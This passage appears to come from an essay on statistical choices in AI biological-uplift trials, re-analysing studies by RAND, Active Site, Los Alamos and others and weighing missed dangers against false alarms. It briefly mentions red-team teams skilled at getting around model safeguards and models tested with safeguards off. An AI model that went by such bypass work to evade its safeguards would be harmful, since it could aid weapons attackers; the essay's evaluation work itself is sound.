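Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At an alpha of 0.05, the first two terms sum to −1.645 + 1.960 ≈ 0.315. For a two-sided power of 41%, the third term is about −0.23, and the formula gives 53%, close to the exact figure for the t-test. The choice between one-sided and two-sided tests matters less in studies with more participants. By the same formula, a study with 80% power in a two-sided test would have 88% in a one-sided test, a gain of 8 percentage points instead of 13.

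### Why one direction may be enough

The protocol *A randomized, controlled, prospective trial to evaluate the haemostatic effect of Lyostypt* quotes a criterion for one-sided tests from a statistics text. Researchers may use a one-sided test only if they would respond to a large effect in the other direction exactly as they would to no effect. In that trial, surgeons would keep using the standard product to stop bleeding whether the new one was worse or no better. An uplift study seems to meet the criterion too, because a developer may restrict a model that helps people with a dangerous task but has no such reason to restrict one that has no effect or makes them worse at it.

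Parmar, Sydes and Morris (2016), in *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?*, make the same argument about trials of new treatments. Doctors won't adopt a new treatment if it proves significantly worse than the old one or if there is no difference. Researchers who use a two-sided test at 5% are therefore in effect using a one-sided test at 2.5%, which may be stricter than they intended.

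Research on harm also offers precedents for one-sided tests. Liang and colleagues give the example of testing whether a chemical in can linings harms children or pregnant women. The product needs a warning label if the chemical is harmful, but not if it is neutral or beneficial. *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* uses the example of testing whether a drug's side effects are more frequent than a placebo's, where the possibility that they are less frequent is "not worth testing".

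One-sided tests are uncommon. Liang and colleagues cite reviews in which over 90% of some 2,700 published hypotheses predicted a direction, but *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* found explicit one-sided tests in only 4% of articles. Most articles in that survey didn't state the direction of their tests, so the true figure may be higher.

### Why researchers often test both directions

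A model can make people worse at a task if they trust its wrong answers or waste time trying to get around its refusals. A large negative effect would be worth knowing about even if it didn't lead to a restriction, because it might mean that participants used the model badly or that something went wrong in the experiment. With a one-sided test, researchers would report such a result the same way as no effect.

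Researchers can learn about negative effects without losing as much power as they would with a standard two-sided test. They can report a confidence interval, which shows which positive or negative effects are compatible with the data. They can also divide alpha unequally, for example by using 0.045 to test for uplift and 0.005 to test for a negative effect. With 25 people per arm, this split would give 52% power to detect a medium uplift, almost as much as a one-sided test.

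Moyé (2006), in *One-Sided Versus Two-Sided Testing*, objects more strongly to one-sided tests. He believes that medical researchers who test only for benefit assume that their treatment can do no harm, an assumption that has often proved false and dangerous to patients. But in an uplift study, the one-sided test checks for harm and ignores only the possibility that the model makes an attacker less capable. Moyé's concern for safety is therefore a reason to keep the full alpha on the side of uplift.

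A more serious problem is that researchers may choose the test after seeing the data. *The Search for Significance*, a study of p-values in experimental psychology, notes that readers can't verify when researchers chose a one-sided test, so some researchers may switch to one after a two-sided test isn't significant. If they test in whichever direction the difference went, their false-positive rate is 10% instead of 5%. Liang and colleagues recommend that researchers fix the direction in advance, for instance by pre-registering it.

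A developer that hopes to find no uplift has the opposite incentive. If the one-sided p-value were 0.04, the developer could switch to a two-sided test, report 0.08 and call the choice conservative. Few readers would suspect p-hacking, because they associate it with making results significant. A dated plan would also prevent this.

In drug trials, regulators remove the advantage of one-sided tests. In its 1998 guidance on statistical principles, the FDA calls the choice between one-sided and two-sided tests controversial, asks companies to justify one-sided tests in advance, and prefers that companies run them at half the usual two-sided level, 0.025 instead of 0.05. With 25 people per arm, the one-sided test then requires the same t as the two-sided test, 2.01, and has the same 41% power to detect the medium effect.

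The FDA's reason is consistency with two-sided confidence intervals. The 95% interval for the team that observed an uplift of 1 point runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 points. It includes zero even though the one-sided test at 0.05 is significant, which may confuse readers. The team could avoid the mismatch without losing power by reporting a 90% interval, which runs from about 0.05 to 1.95 points and excludes zero whenever the one-sided test finds significant uplift.

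The halved level also protects patients from companies that want to show a benefit. The same guidance requires less evidence for harm. Trial monitors who look at the results early generally need stronger evidence to stop a trial because the drug works than because it is unsafe. An uplift team that adopts 0.025 because drug trials use it is applying a standard meant for showing benefit to a question about harm.

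### Where 0.05 comes from

The usual 5% significance level goes back to Fisher's *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925). In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, counting both sides. Fisher found it "convenient" to use this point, nearly two standard deviations, as the limit for judging a deviation significant. He gave no calculation of the harm that false positives or false negatives would do.

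Fisher's 0.05 rule counted deviations in both directions, so a one-sided test at 0.05 is more lenient. In a large sample, it requires only 1.645 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 under both Fisher's rule and the FDA's one-sided level of 0.025. The halved level therefore has a long history, but that doesn't show it suits a safety test, because Fisher chose his limit for convenience.

Fisher also warned that small effects would be missed with too little data, and that lowering the standard of significance would not solve this. The example mostly supports him. With 25 people per arm, raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.10 in a one-sided test increases the power to detect a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations only from 17% to 28%, and doubles the false-positive rate.

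The founders of modern statistical testing did not want a universal significance threshold. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, a review of significance thresholds, points out that Neyman and Pearson never recommended a fixed one. Fisher later wrote that no scientific worker uses the same level in all circumstances. The FDA describes 5% or less as the convention, but says that the choice may depend on how plausible the hypothesis is and what impact the results are meant to have, and that other levels may sometimes be preferable.

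### The proposal to use 0.005

In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) propose lowering the default significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. They argue first that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence. They measure evidence with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Under reasonable assumptions, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 2.5 to 3.4 in favour of a real effect, while a p-value of 0.005 corresponds to about 14 to 26.

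The second argument concerns the share of significant results that are false. Suppose that one in every 11 hypotheses researchers test is true, which Benjamin and colleagues consider realistic for psychology experiments. Even with perfect power, the ten false hypotheses produce 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 false positives on average for each true positive, so a third of the significant results are false. At a threshold of 0.005, the share is about 5%. Benjamin and colleagues also report that a large replication project in psychology reproduced 50% of the results with p-values below 0.005, but only 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

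Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, share the concern about unreliable findings but reject a new universal threshold. They calculate that the difference between the two replication rates has a p-value of 0.015, which is only "suggestive" by the proposal's own standard. P-hacking could also explain some of the difference, since results that researchers have pushed just below 0.05 are less likely to replicate. It is also unclear whether the odds of 1 to 10 describe all hypotheses in science, those in one field or those of one researcher.

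This last objection matters for uplift studies, where the odds may be very different. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of giving a medium uplift, and researchers use the one-sided test at 0.05 with 25 people per arm. Only about 8% of their significant results will be false positives. The share of non-significant results that miss a real uplift is more worrying, at about 33%. With a two-sided test at 0.005, that share rises to about 46%, so a non-significant result would tell the researchers almost nothing beyond the 50% chance they started with.

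The two groups agree that a stricter level needs more participants. To keep 80% power at 0.005, a study needs about 70% more people with a two-sided test and, according to Lakens and colleagues, 88% more with a one-sided test. Benjamin and colleagues think the larger studies would be worth it, because scientists would waste less effort building on false results. Lakens and colleagues fear that larger studies would leave less money for replication and discourage research on people who are hard to recruit. Uplift teams already have trouble recruiting, especially when they need experts.

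Lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.005 without adding participants greatly reduces power. With 25 people per arm, the power to detect a medium effect falls to 19% in a one-sided test and 13% in a two-sided one. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests reduces power by the same amount, because it also divides alpha by ten.

Benjamin and colleagues limit their proposal in ways that make it less suitable as a rule for deciding whether to release a model. They describe it as a standard of evidence, "not standards for policy action", and accept that the threshold should depend partly on how serious a false positive is relative to a false negative. They also want researchers to call results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive" and gather more data where possible. A developer that followed this advice would report a two-sided p-value of 0.03 as suggestive evidence of uplift rather than as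 a finding of no significant uplift.

The 2026 guidelines for randomized trials in AI evaluation recommend a significance level of 0.005 for novel claims about AI's impact. This makes uplift harder to declare when researchers test whether there is any, but it makes a model harder to clear when the developer has to show that any uplift is smaller than half a standard deviation. With 25 people per arm, the chance of clearing a model that gives no uplift would fall from 54% to 19%.

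Lakens and colleagues argue that researchers should justify their alpha before collecting data, ideally by comparing harms and benefits, and let others examine their reasons. The chosen alpha could be above 0.05. Parmar and colleagues consider a higher alpha for rare diseases, where a single trial may be the only chance in years to find a better treatment, so failing to detect one is especially harmful. For one bone cancer trial, they calculate that switching to a one-sided test would cut the number of patients needed from 820 to 646, and that also raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.08 would cut it to 527. Uplift researchers could make a similar case, but a developer that tests one model after another would accumulate more false alarms at a higher alpha.

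### How the choices compound

The table compares these choices, and adds a two-sided test with a correction for 50 tests, again with 25 people per arm:

| Test | Chance of declaring uplift if there is none | Observed difference needed (standard deviations) | Power if d = 0.5 | Power if d = 0.8 | People per arm for 80% power if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, 0.05 | 5% | 0.47 | 54% | 87% | 51 |
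| Two-sided, 0.05 | 2.5% | 0.57 | 41% | 79% | 64 |
| Two-sided, 0.005 | 0.25% | 0.83 | 13% | 46% | 109 |
| Two-sided, 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.99 | 5% | 27% | 140 |

Of these choices, sidedness matters least. Switching from a one-sided to a two-sided test lowers the power to detect a medium effect from 54% to 41% in a single test, and from 8% to 5% after a correction for 50 tests. The switch can still change whether a borderline result is significant. In a single one-sided test, which is what OpenAI used, the experts' gain of 0.88 points in total accuracy would be significant if the standard deviation of their scores were below about 1.9 points. In a two-sided test, the standard deviation would have to be below about 1.5 points.

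In the last row, the probability of a false alarm on a given outcome is 1 in 2,000, while the probability of missing a medium effect is about 95%. A miss is about 1,900 times as likely as a false alarm, whereas Cohen's convention makes it four times as likely. A team that was even stricter, using two-sided tests and a significance level of 0.005 corrected for 50 tests, would detect a medium effect on a given outcome about 1% of the time and a large one about 10% of the time.

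## What other uplift studies chose, and whether it changed their verdicts

A strict enough combination of conventions can hide almost any moderate uplift, and OpenAI's footnote is one clear case. Other uplift researchers made their own choices about significance level, correction, and whether to use one- or two-sided tests. Several published enough detail for anyone to repeat their tests with different choices, and for most of these, the main conclusion stays the same.

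### A difference in the wrong direction

RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in January 2024, the same month as OpenAI's study. It tested two language models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three people wrote attack plans, spending at most 80 hours per person. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a model. Experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a 9-point scale, and the researchers combined the two scores into a measure of viability.

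Teams with a model averaged 3.30 points and teams without one averaged 3.52. Mouton and colleagues at RAND reported a t-value of −0.49 and a p-value of 0.64 for the difference. They also published every team's score, and a two-sided t-test that allows the two groups to have different variances reproduces both values.

No other choice of test would have shown uplift, because the teams with a model scored lower on average than the internet-only teams. A one-sided test for uplift gives a p-value of 0.68, or 0.70 if teams are compared only with others in the same scenario. The four teams with the better of the two models scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams, but the one-sided p-value for that difference is still about 0.44. A multiple-comparison correction would only have made significance harder to reach.

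The choice of teams doesn't change RAND's verdict either. RAND ran three extra teams with models, two with little experience of biology or language models and one of experts in getting around safeguards. The experts wrote the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24, though fewer judges scored it and it skipped the discussion that lowered the other teams' scores. Adding only that team would raise the average with a model to 3.52, the same as the average without one.

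The RAND study was unlikely to detect a moderate uplift. With four teams in one group and eight in the other, a one-sided test at 0.05 has about 19% power to detect a medium effect and detects a large one about a third of the time. For 80% power to detect a medium effect, RAND would have needed 51 teams in each group, or 306 people in total. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to 0.8 points, and its upper end is nearly one standard deviation.

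RAND concluded that planning such attacks currently lies beyond the models' "capability frontier". The significance test supports this only weakly, but the scores are better evidence. A plan needed at least 7 points to count as satisfactory, and even at the top of the confidence interval, the models would have raised the average only to about 4.3. The data are therefore consistent with a large improvement in poor plans, but not with one that would have made the average plan workable. The study also tested the models with their safeguards on, and one of the two refused many of the teams' detailed questions.

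### A trial in which almost nobody finished

In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran a much larger trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks without human guidance. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

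The researchers pre-registered completion of all three core tasks as the primary outcome, with a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, and used Fisher's exact test. Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759, and a two-sided test gives about 0.75. As in RAND's study, the internet-only group did slightly better, so a more lenient convention could not have turned the result into a finding of uplift.

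The trial was still inconclusive, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for. They had expected completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have given 90% power with 75 people per arm. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them, which would have given roughly 76% power with the test the researchers used for planning. The protocols were much harder for novices than the pilot tests had suggested.

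Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so the sample contained little information despite its size. One or two people could have changed which arm had more successes. With five successes in the internet arm, the model arm would have needed 13 for a significant result.

The researchers recalculated their power using the success rate they had observed in the internet arm. They expressed the effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) in the two arms. They estimated about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and 73% power to detect a tripling.

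Even these figures may be too high. They are close to what a z-test would give, and a z-test uses an approximation suited to large counts. Fisher's exact test is more cautious when counts are small, and by a rough calculation it had only about 23% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

The base rate, meaning the success rate without a model, also determines how many people a new trial would need. To detect a doubling of the odds with 80% power in a one-sided z-test, researchers would need about 140 people per arm if 18.8% succeeded without a model, and about 320 if 6.6% did.

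The trial provides useful evidence about the absolute size of the uplift. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. This trial's interval excludes an uplift that large on the core tasks as a whole. The relative effect is much less certain, because the data are consistent with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

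After seeing these results, the researchers fitted a hierarchical model, which pools information across tasks. It estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of a positive effect was 85.5%.

Scoring tasks as pass or fail also hid partial progress. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model arm than of the control arm succeeded. The choice of outcome therefore affected how helpful the models looked, even though no choice of significance test would have made the primary outcome significant.

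### The result that did depend on the test

The Active Site researchers also tested success on each of four tasks separately. They didn't correct for running four tests, because each task reflected a distinct laboratory skill and they thought a correction would be "overly conservative". Their choice agrees with Rubin's rule that separate claims about particular outcomes need no correction.

On cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. The one-sided p-value was 0.059, just short of significance. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% and the p-value was 0.025. Other tests of the same counts give different verdicts:

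| Test of the cell-culture result | p-value, all 153 participants | p-value, 128 full attenders |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided Fisher's exact test (the one the trial used) | 0.059 | 0.025 |
| Two-sided Fisher's exact test | about 0.10 | 0.0504 |
| One-sided z-test | 0.042 | 0.016 |
| Two-sided z-test | 0.084 | 0.032 |

The result for full attenders narrowly loses significance under a two-sided Fisher's test. A Bonferroni correction for four tests lowers the threshold to 0.0125, which none of the eight p-values meets. No result is significant under Holm's method either, because it also starts at 0.0125, or under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because the p-values for the other three tasks are too large for it to relax the threshold.

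The z-test, which the researchers had originally pre-registered, shows a significant uplift in cell culture among all participants. They replaced it because so few people succeeded that its approximation was unreliable. That was a good reason to drop it for the core tasks, which nine people completed, but not for cell culture, where there were 95 successes and 58 failures.

Fisher's test gives a larger p-value partly because the number of successes has to be a whole number. With a 5% threshold, its real false-positive rate is therefore usually below 5%. The researchers switched tests before they knew who was in which arm, so they can't have done it to influence this result.

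Readers should also be careful with the figure for full attenders. Having a model may affect who keeps coming, so leaving out people who missed sessions can undo the balance that random assignment creates. The researchers left out similar numbers from each arm, 13 from the model arm and 12 from the other, and two of those left out of each arm had succeeded at cell culture despite missing sessions. In their plan, this analysis was supporting evidence and the analysis of all participants was the main one.

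A stricter analyst might not count the cell-culture result. If the researchers had tested their outcomes in a fixed order, starting with the core tasks, they would have had to stop at the first test.

The choice of family also affects whether the result for speed is significant. Over the eight weeks, people with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. A one-sided log-rank test, which compares the times at which people succeed, gave a p-value of 0.012. The researchers ran this test on all five tasks, and the result passes a Bonferroni threshold for four tasks (0.0125) but not for five (0.01).

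A global test avoids choosing among the four tasks. Their z-statistics are 1.73, −0.47, 1.10 and 0.85, which add up to 3.21. If success on one task were unrelated to success on the others, the one-sided p-value would be 0.055. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, it would be about 0.12. The evidence for a general benefit is suggestive, but the p-value would be below 0.05 only if success on one task made success on another less likely.

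### Groups too small for any convention

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempt a three-day biology task. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it.

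The researchers reported no p-values and said the study was too small for statistical significance. Fisher's exact test gives p-values of 0.26 one-sided and 0.52 two-sided for the first attempt, and 0.50 one-sided after the second. If one person in the internet group succeeded, all five people with the model would have had to succeed for a one-sided test to be significant at the 0.05 level.

A study this small, with five people in each group, could not have shown uplift on a pass-or-fail outcome at the 0.001 level that OpenAI seems to have used after its correction. Even if everyone with the model had succeeded and everyone without it had failed, the one-sided p-value would have been 1 in 252, or about 0.004.

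Romero-Severson and colleagues think formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how the model changes what they do. This can show how uplift works. One useful observation from early trials was that a version of ChatGPT told people to press red buttons their equipment didn't have. But leaving out the test doesn't remove the uncertainty. Three successes against one would still be weak evidence, and a developer would still have to decide how to act on it.

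The Los Alamos task also had the opposite problem from Active Site's, since most of the control group eventually finished it. This was partly because an expert helped people who got stuck, and it left little room for a model to help more than the internet did. The researchers recommend tasks that very few people can complete without AI, but Active Site's experience suggests that a task can also be so hard that few people complete it even with AI. A doubling of the odds is easiest to detect when about half of all participants succeed. Researchers then need about 104 people per arm for 80% power, compared with 320 at Active Site's base rate.

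Anthropic's early trials were almost as small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

With nine people per group, a one-sided test at 0.05 needs an observed difference of 0.82 standard deviations to reach significance. It has about 27% power to detect a medium effect and about 49% to detect a large one. A two-sided test needs a difference of 1.0 standard deviation, and a one-sided test corrected for 50 outcomes needs 1.74. With groups this small, the choice of test and correction matters a great deal if the model's effect is large, but no ordinary choice gives a good chance of detecting a medium effect.

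### An effect too large for the convention to matter

The clearest positive result comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Scale AI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and two universities. It gave 57 novices questions and computer-based tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered most of the questions, alternating between working with language models and working with only the internet. The other 47, who could program, usually did one coding task each under one of these two conditions.

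According to the abstract, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the main text shows that this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so people with models were roughly three and a half times as likely to answer correctly, which is still a very large effect.

No common convention would change this verdict. The interval implies a p-value far below one in a million, which would be significant in a two-sided test at 0.005 even after correcting for 50 outcomes. A bigger concern is that the interval may be too narrow, because answers from the same ten people are not independent and Zhang and colleagues don't name the statistical method they used. But the interval would have to be almost three times as wide, on the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios, to include no effect.

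The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, but only in their qualitative analysis of how people worked and wrote, which covered measures such as answer length and how often people expressed frustration. They report better performance with models on seven of the eight separate benchmarks and say that only the eighth showed no significant difference, but they describe no correction for these accuracy results.

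The largest of these separate gains would probably have remained statistically significant after a correction. On one benchmark with 60 questions, accuracy was 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them. If each condition produced about 60 independent answers, Fisher's exact test would give a one-sided p-value below 0.001, which is under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00625 for eight benchmarks.

The base rate here was around 5%, as low as in Active Site's trial, but each of the ten people answered many questions, and the models had a much larger effect on the answers than on laboratory work. A low base rate leads to a null result only when the effect or the number of observations is too small to make up for it.

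The study has weaknesses that changing the significance level cannot fix. The ten participants alternated between conditions in a fixed pattern instead of at random, and everyone knew when they could use a model. A few found benchmark questions posted online. The study also tested answers on a computer, and Active Site's participants had much more trouble turning similar help into finished laboratory work.

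### What developers report about newer models

Some developers decide which safeguards a model needs without asking whether uplift is statistically significant. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers weapons-acquisition trials and other tests. On this evidence, the company could not rule out uplift at the level where its policy requires stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, so it released the model with those safeguards. Under this rule, a small, inconclusive trial counts against releasing a model without the stronger safeguards, although it would count in favour of doing so if the rule required only "no significant uplift".

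Meta has published less that outsiders can check. In its 2025 model card for Llama 4, the company says it tested whether the model could make malicious actors more capable, but it gives no results, so there is no verdict to recalculate. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies, including Meta, and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. The list omits OpenAI's 2024 study, so it is not a complete history of such trials.

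The newer trials come from the developer. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, reports that people with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in the virology trial, compared with 6.6 for people with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, the assessors judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

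The comparison with Opus 4.6 measures progress between models, not uplift relative to the internet. If an older model already gives substantial uplift, a new one could show no significant improvement over it and still be dangerous.

Anthropic judged from many kinds of evidence that its later models provide substantial uplift. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", where "significantly" refers to the size of the help, not a p-value. It judged that the model did not cross its higher threshold, for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same verdict for Mythos 5.1, which it says could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

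MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that most of Anthropic's case for staying below the higher threshold depends on human testers. In tests with experts and non-experts, the model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. These results are evidence of what the model can't yet do, but they don't include an uplift estimate with an interval.

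Independent randomized trials have not kept pace with new models. Participants in Active Site's trial used models from mid-2025, and those in the Scale AI and SecureBio study used models from about the same time. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The trial's co-author at METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year to check the faster benchmark tests. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but the co-author considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

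### What decided each verdict

The table compares the studies that published enough figures to recalculate, and includes OpenAI's for reference. "Other conventions" means a one-sided or two-sided test at a significance level of 0.05 or 0.005, with or without a correction.

| Study and outcome | Sample | Test the researchers used | Result | Could other conventions change the verdict? | What mainly decided it |
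|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, viability of plans | 8 teams with a model, 4 without | Two-sided t-test | p = 0.64 | No | The difference favoured the internet-only teams, and there were few teams |
| OpenAI, total accuracy | 25 people per arm in each of two cohorts | One-sided t-test with a Bonferroni correction | Not significant | Yes, without the correction | The correction |
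| Romero-Severson and colleagues, first attempt | 5 people per arm | None | 3 successes against 1 | No | Sample size |
| Active Site, core tasks | 77 and 76 people | One-sided Fisher's test at 0.05 | p = 0.759 | No | Very few people finished, and slightly more of them had only the internet |
| Active Site, cell culture | 77 and 76 people | One-sided Fisher's test at 0.05, uncorrected | p = 0.059 | Yes, with a z-test | The type of test |
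| Zhang and colleagues, overall accuracy | 57 people, many answering repeatedly | Not named | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | No | The size of the effect |

Test conventions decided one of the five headline results, OpenAI's, and one secondary result, Active Site's finding on cell culture. In both cases, the model group was moderately ahead and the p-value was close enough to a threshold for the choice of convention to matter.

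The other three null or inconclusive results, from RAND, Los Alamos and Active Site's main analysis, would have been the same under any of these conventions, even the more lenient ones. These studies needed more participants, or tasks that a reasonable share of people could complete, to show whether the models gave a moderate uplift.

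## Weighing missed dangers against false alarms

When a result is close to the threshold, as OpenAI's was, the choice of convention determines whether it counts as significant, so researchers need a reason for their choice. One possible reason is the harm each kind of error does. If missing a danger does more harm than raising a false alarm, researchers should accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangers, which in a study of a given size requires raising alpha. OpenAI suspected that missed dangers do more harm, and Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to prioritize avoiding them.

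Medical researchers reason the same way but rank the two errors in the opposite order. A page for patients by EUPATI, a European training programme, says false positives are more serious because a miss wastes useful research but does patients no harm. In both fields, the worse error is the one that exposes people to something new and harmful. In a drug trial, that is a false positive, which can put a useless drug on the market, while a miss leaves patients with the treatments they already had. In an uplift study, it is a miss, which lets the developer release a dangerous model, while a false positive leads the developer to restrict a harmless one.

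### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953) made the classic version of this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

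In the drug example, the claim that the drug is safe needs strong evidence. A standard uplift test instead requires strong evidence that there is uplift, so Rudner's argument supports both using a looser alpha and making the developer show that any uplift is below a set margin.

Rudner applied the argument to significance levels and quoted the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who wrote in 1950 that it is "a subjective matter" which error is more important to avoid. Neyman called the more important error the "error of the first kind", and alpha limits its probability. Most researchers now use "type I error" to mean a false positive, regardless of which error is worse. If missing a danger is the worse error, Neyman's rule would make "the model gives meaningful uplift" the hypothesis under test, as in a non-inferiority test. Lakens (2019) quotes Neyman as later saying that the significance level should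 depend on circumstances that vary between problems.

The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the idea to animal tests of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Too many false positives in these tests lead to overregulation, which costs industry money, while too many false negatives lead to underregulation, which harms people's health. To choose a significance level deliberately, toxicologists have to weigh these consequences against each other.

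Using more animals would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, but a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million. With 50 rats at each dose, researchers can't detect a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate. A dose may therefore look safe only because the study was too small to show the harm.

Douglas also found inductive risk in decisions that come before the statistical test. Pathologists examined the liver slides from one influential dioxin study three times and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The third time, seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer. Graders in an uplift study face similar choices about borderline answers.

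Some philosophers reply that scientists should report how strong the evidence is and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports the strength of the evidence is already accepting a hypothesis about it. This answer is weak because researchers can report a p-value of 0.03 without deciding how bad it would be to release the model. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Douglas answers more practically that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, and that decision-makers never learn about many of the choices behind those statements. For example, OpenAI's study did not report the p-value that readers would need to apply a different threshold.

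Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that social values should not set the standard of evidence. In their view, people have no shared way to settle disagreements about such values, so using them would encourage wishful thinking and make scientific consensus harder to reach. They want to keep judgements about evidence separate from practical decisions.

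An uplift team can largely satisfy both sides. It can publish its estimate and the exact p-value as evidence, and use a significance level based on the relative harm of missed dangers and false alarms only for the decision about the model. Someone who weighs those harms differently can then reach a different decision from the same numbers.

### Calculating the best significance level

To find the alpha that suits a given pair of costs, researchers can calculate the expected cost of error:

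expected cost = P(no uplift) × cost of a false alarm × alpha + P(uplift) × cost of a miss × (1 − power).

Raising alpha increases the first term, but it also increases power, which reduces the second. The best alpha minimizes the total.

Suppose a study has 25 people per arm, and the model gives either no uplift or a medium uplift of 0.5 standard deviations, with equal probability. The researchers use a one-sided test and the normal approximation, which makes the power figures one or two percentage points higher than the t-test figures in earlier tables.

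1. The standard error of the difference is √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.283 standard deviations, so a true uplift of 0.5 is 0.5 ÷ 0.283 ≈ 1.77 standard errors.
2. Let R be P(no uplift) × cost of a false alarm, divided by P(uplift) × cost of a miss. At the best threshold, the observed difference is exactly R times as probable if there is uplift as if there is none. Below that point, an alarm costs more on average than it saves.
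3. For normal distributions, this puts the threshold at 1.77/2 + ln(R)/1.77 standard errors.
4. If the two errors cost the same, R is 1 and ln(R) is 0. The threshold is 0.88 standard errors, or 0.25 standard deviations, which is halfway between no uplift and medium uplift. The chance of exceeding it by luck is about 0.19, and so is the chance of missing a real uplift.

Other costs give very different answers:

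| Cost of a false alarm relative to a miss | Best alpha | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 49 times | 0.001 | 9% |
| 20 times | 0.005 | 21% |
| 3.8 times | 0.05 | 55% |
| Equal | 0.19 | 81% |
| One-half | 0.31 | 90% |
| One-tenth | 0.66 | 99% |

For a single outcome, the significance level of 0.001 that OpenAI seems to have used is best only if a false alarm is about 49 times as bad as a miss, or if the two errors are equally bad and the chance of uplift is only 2%. OpenAI gave no sign of believing either, and it thought misses might be worse.

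This comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because its threshold came from correcting for about 50 tests. Weighing missed dangers against false alarms supports a looser alpha for one primary outcome or a composite score, but it doesn't justify running dozens of tests at that alpha and acting on any significant result.

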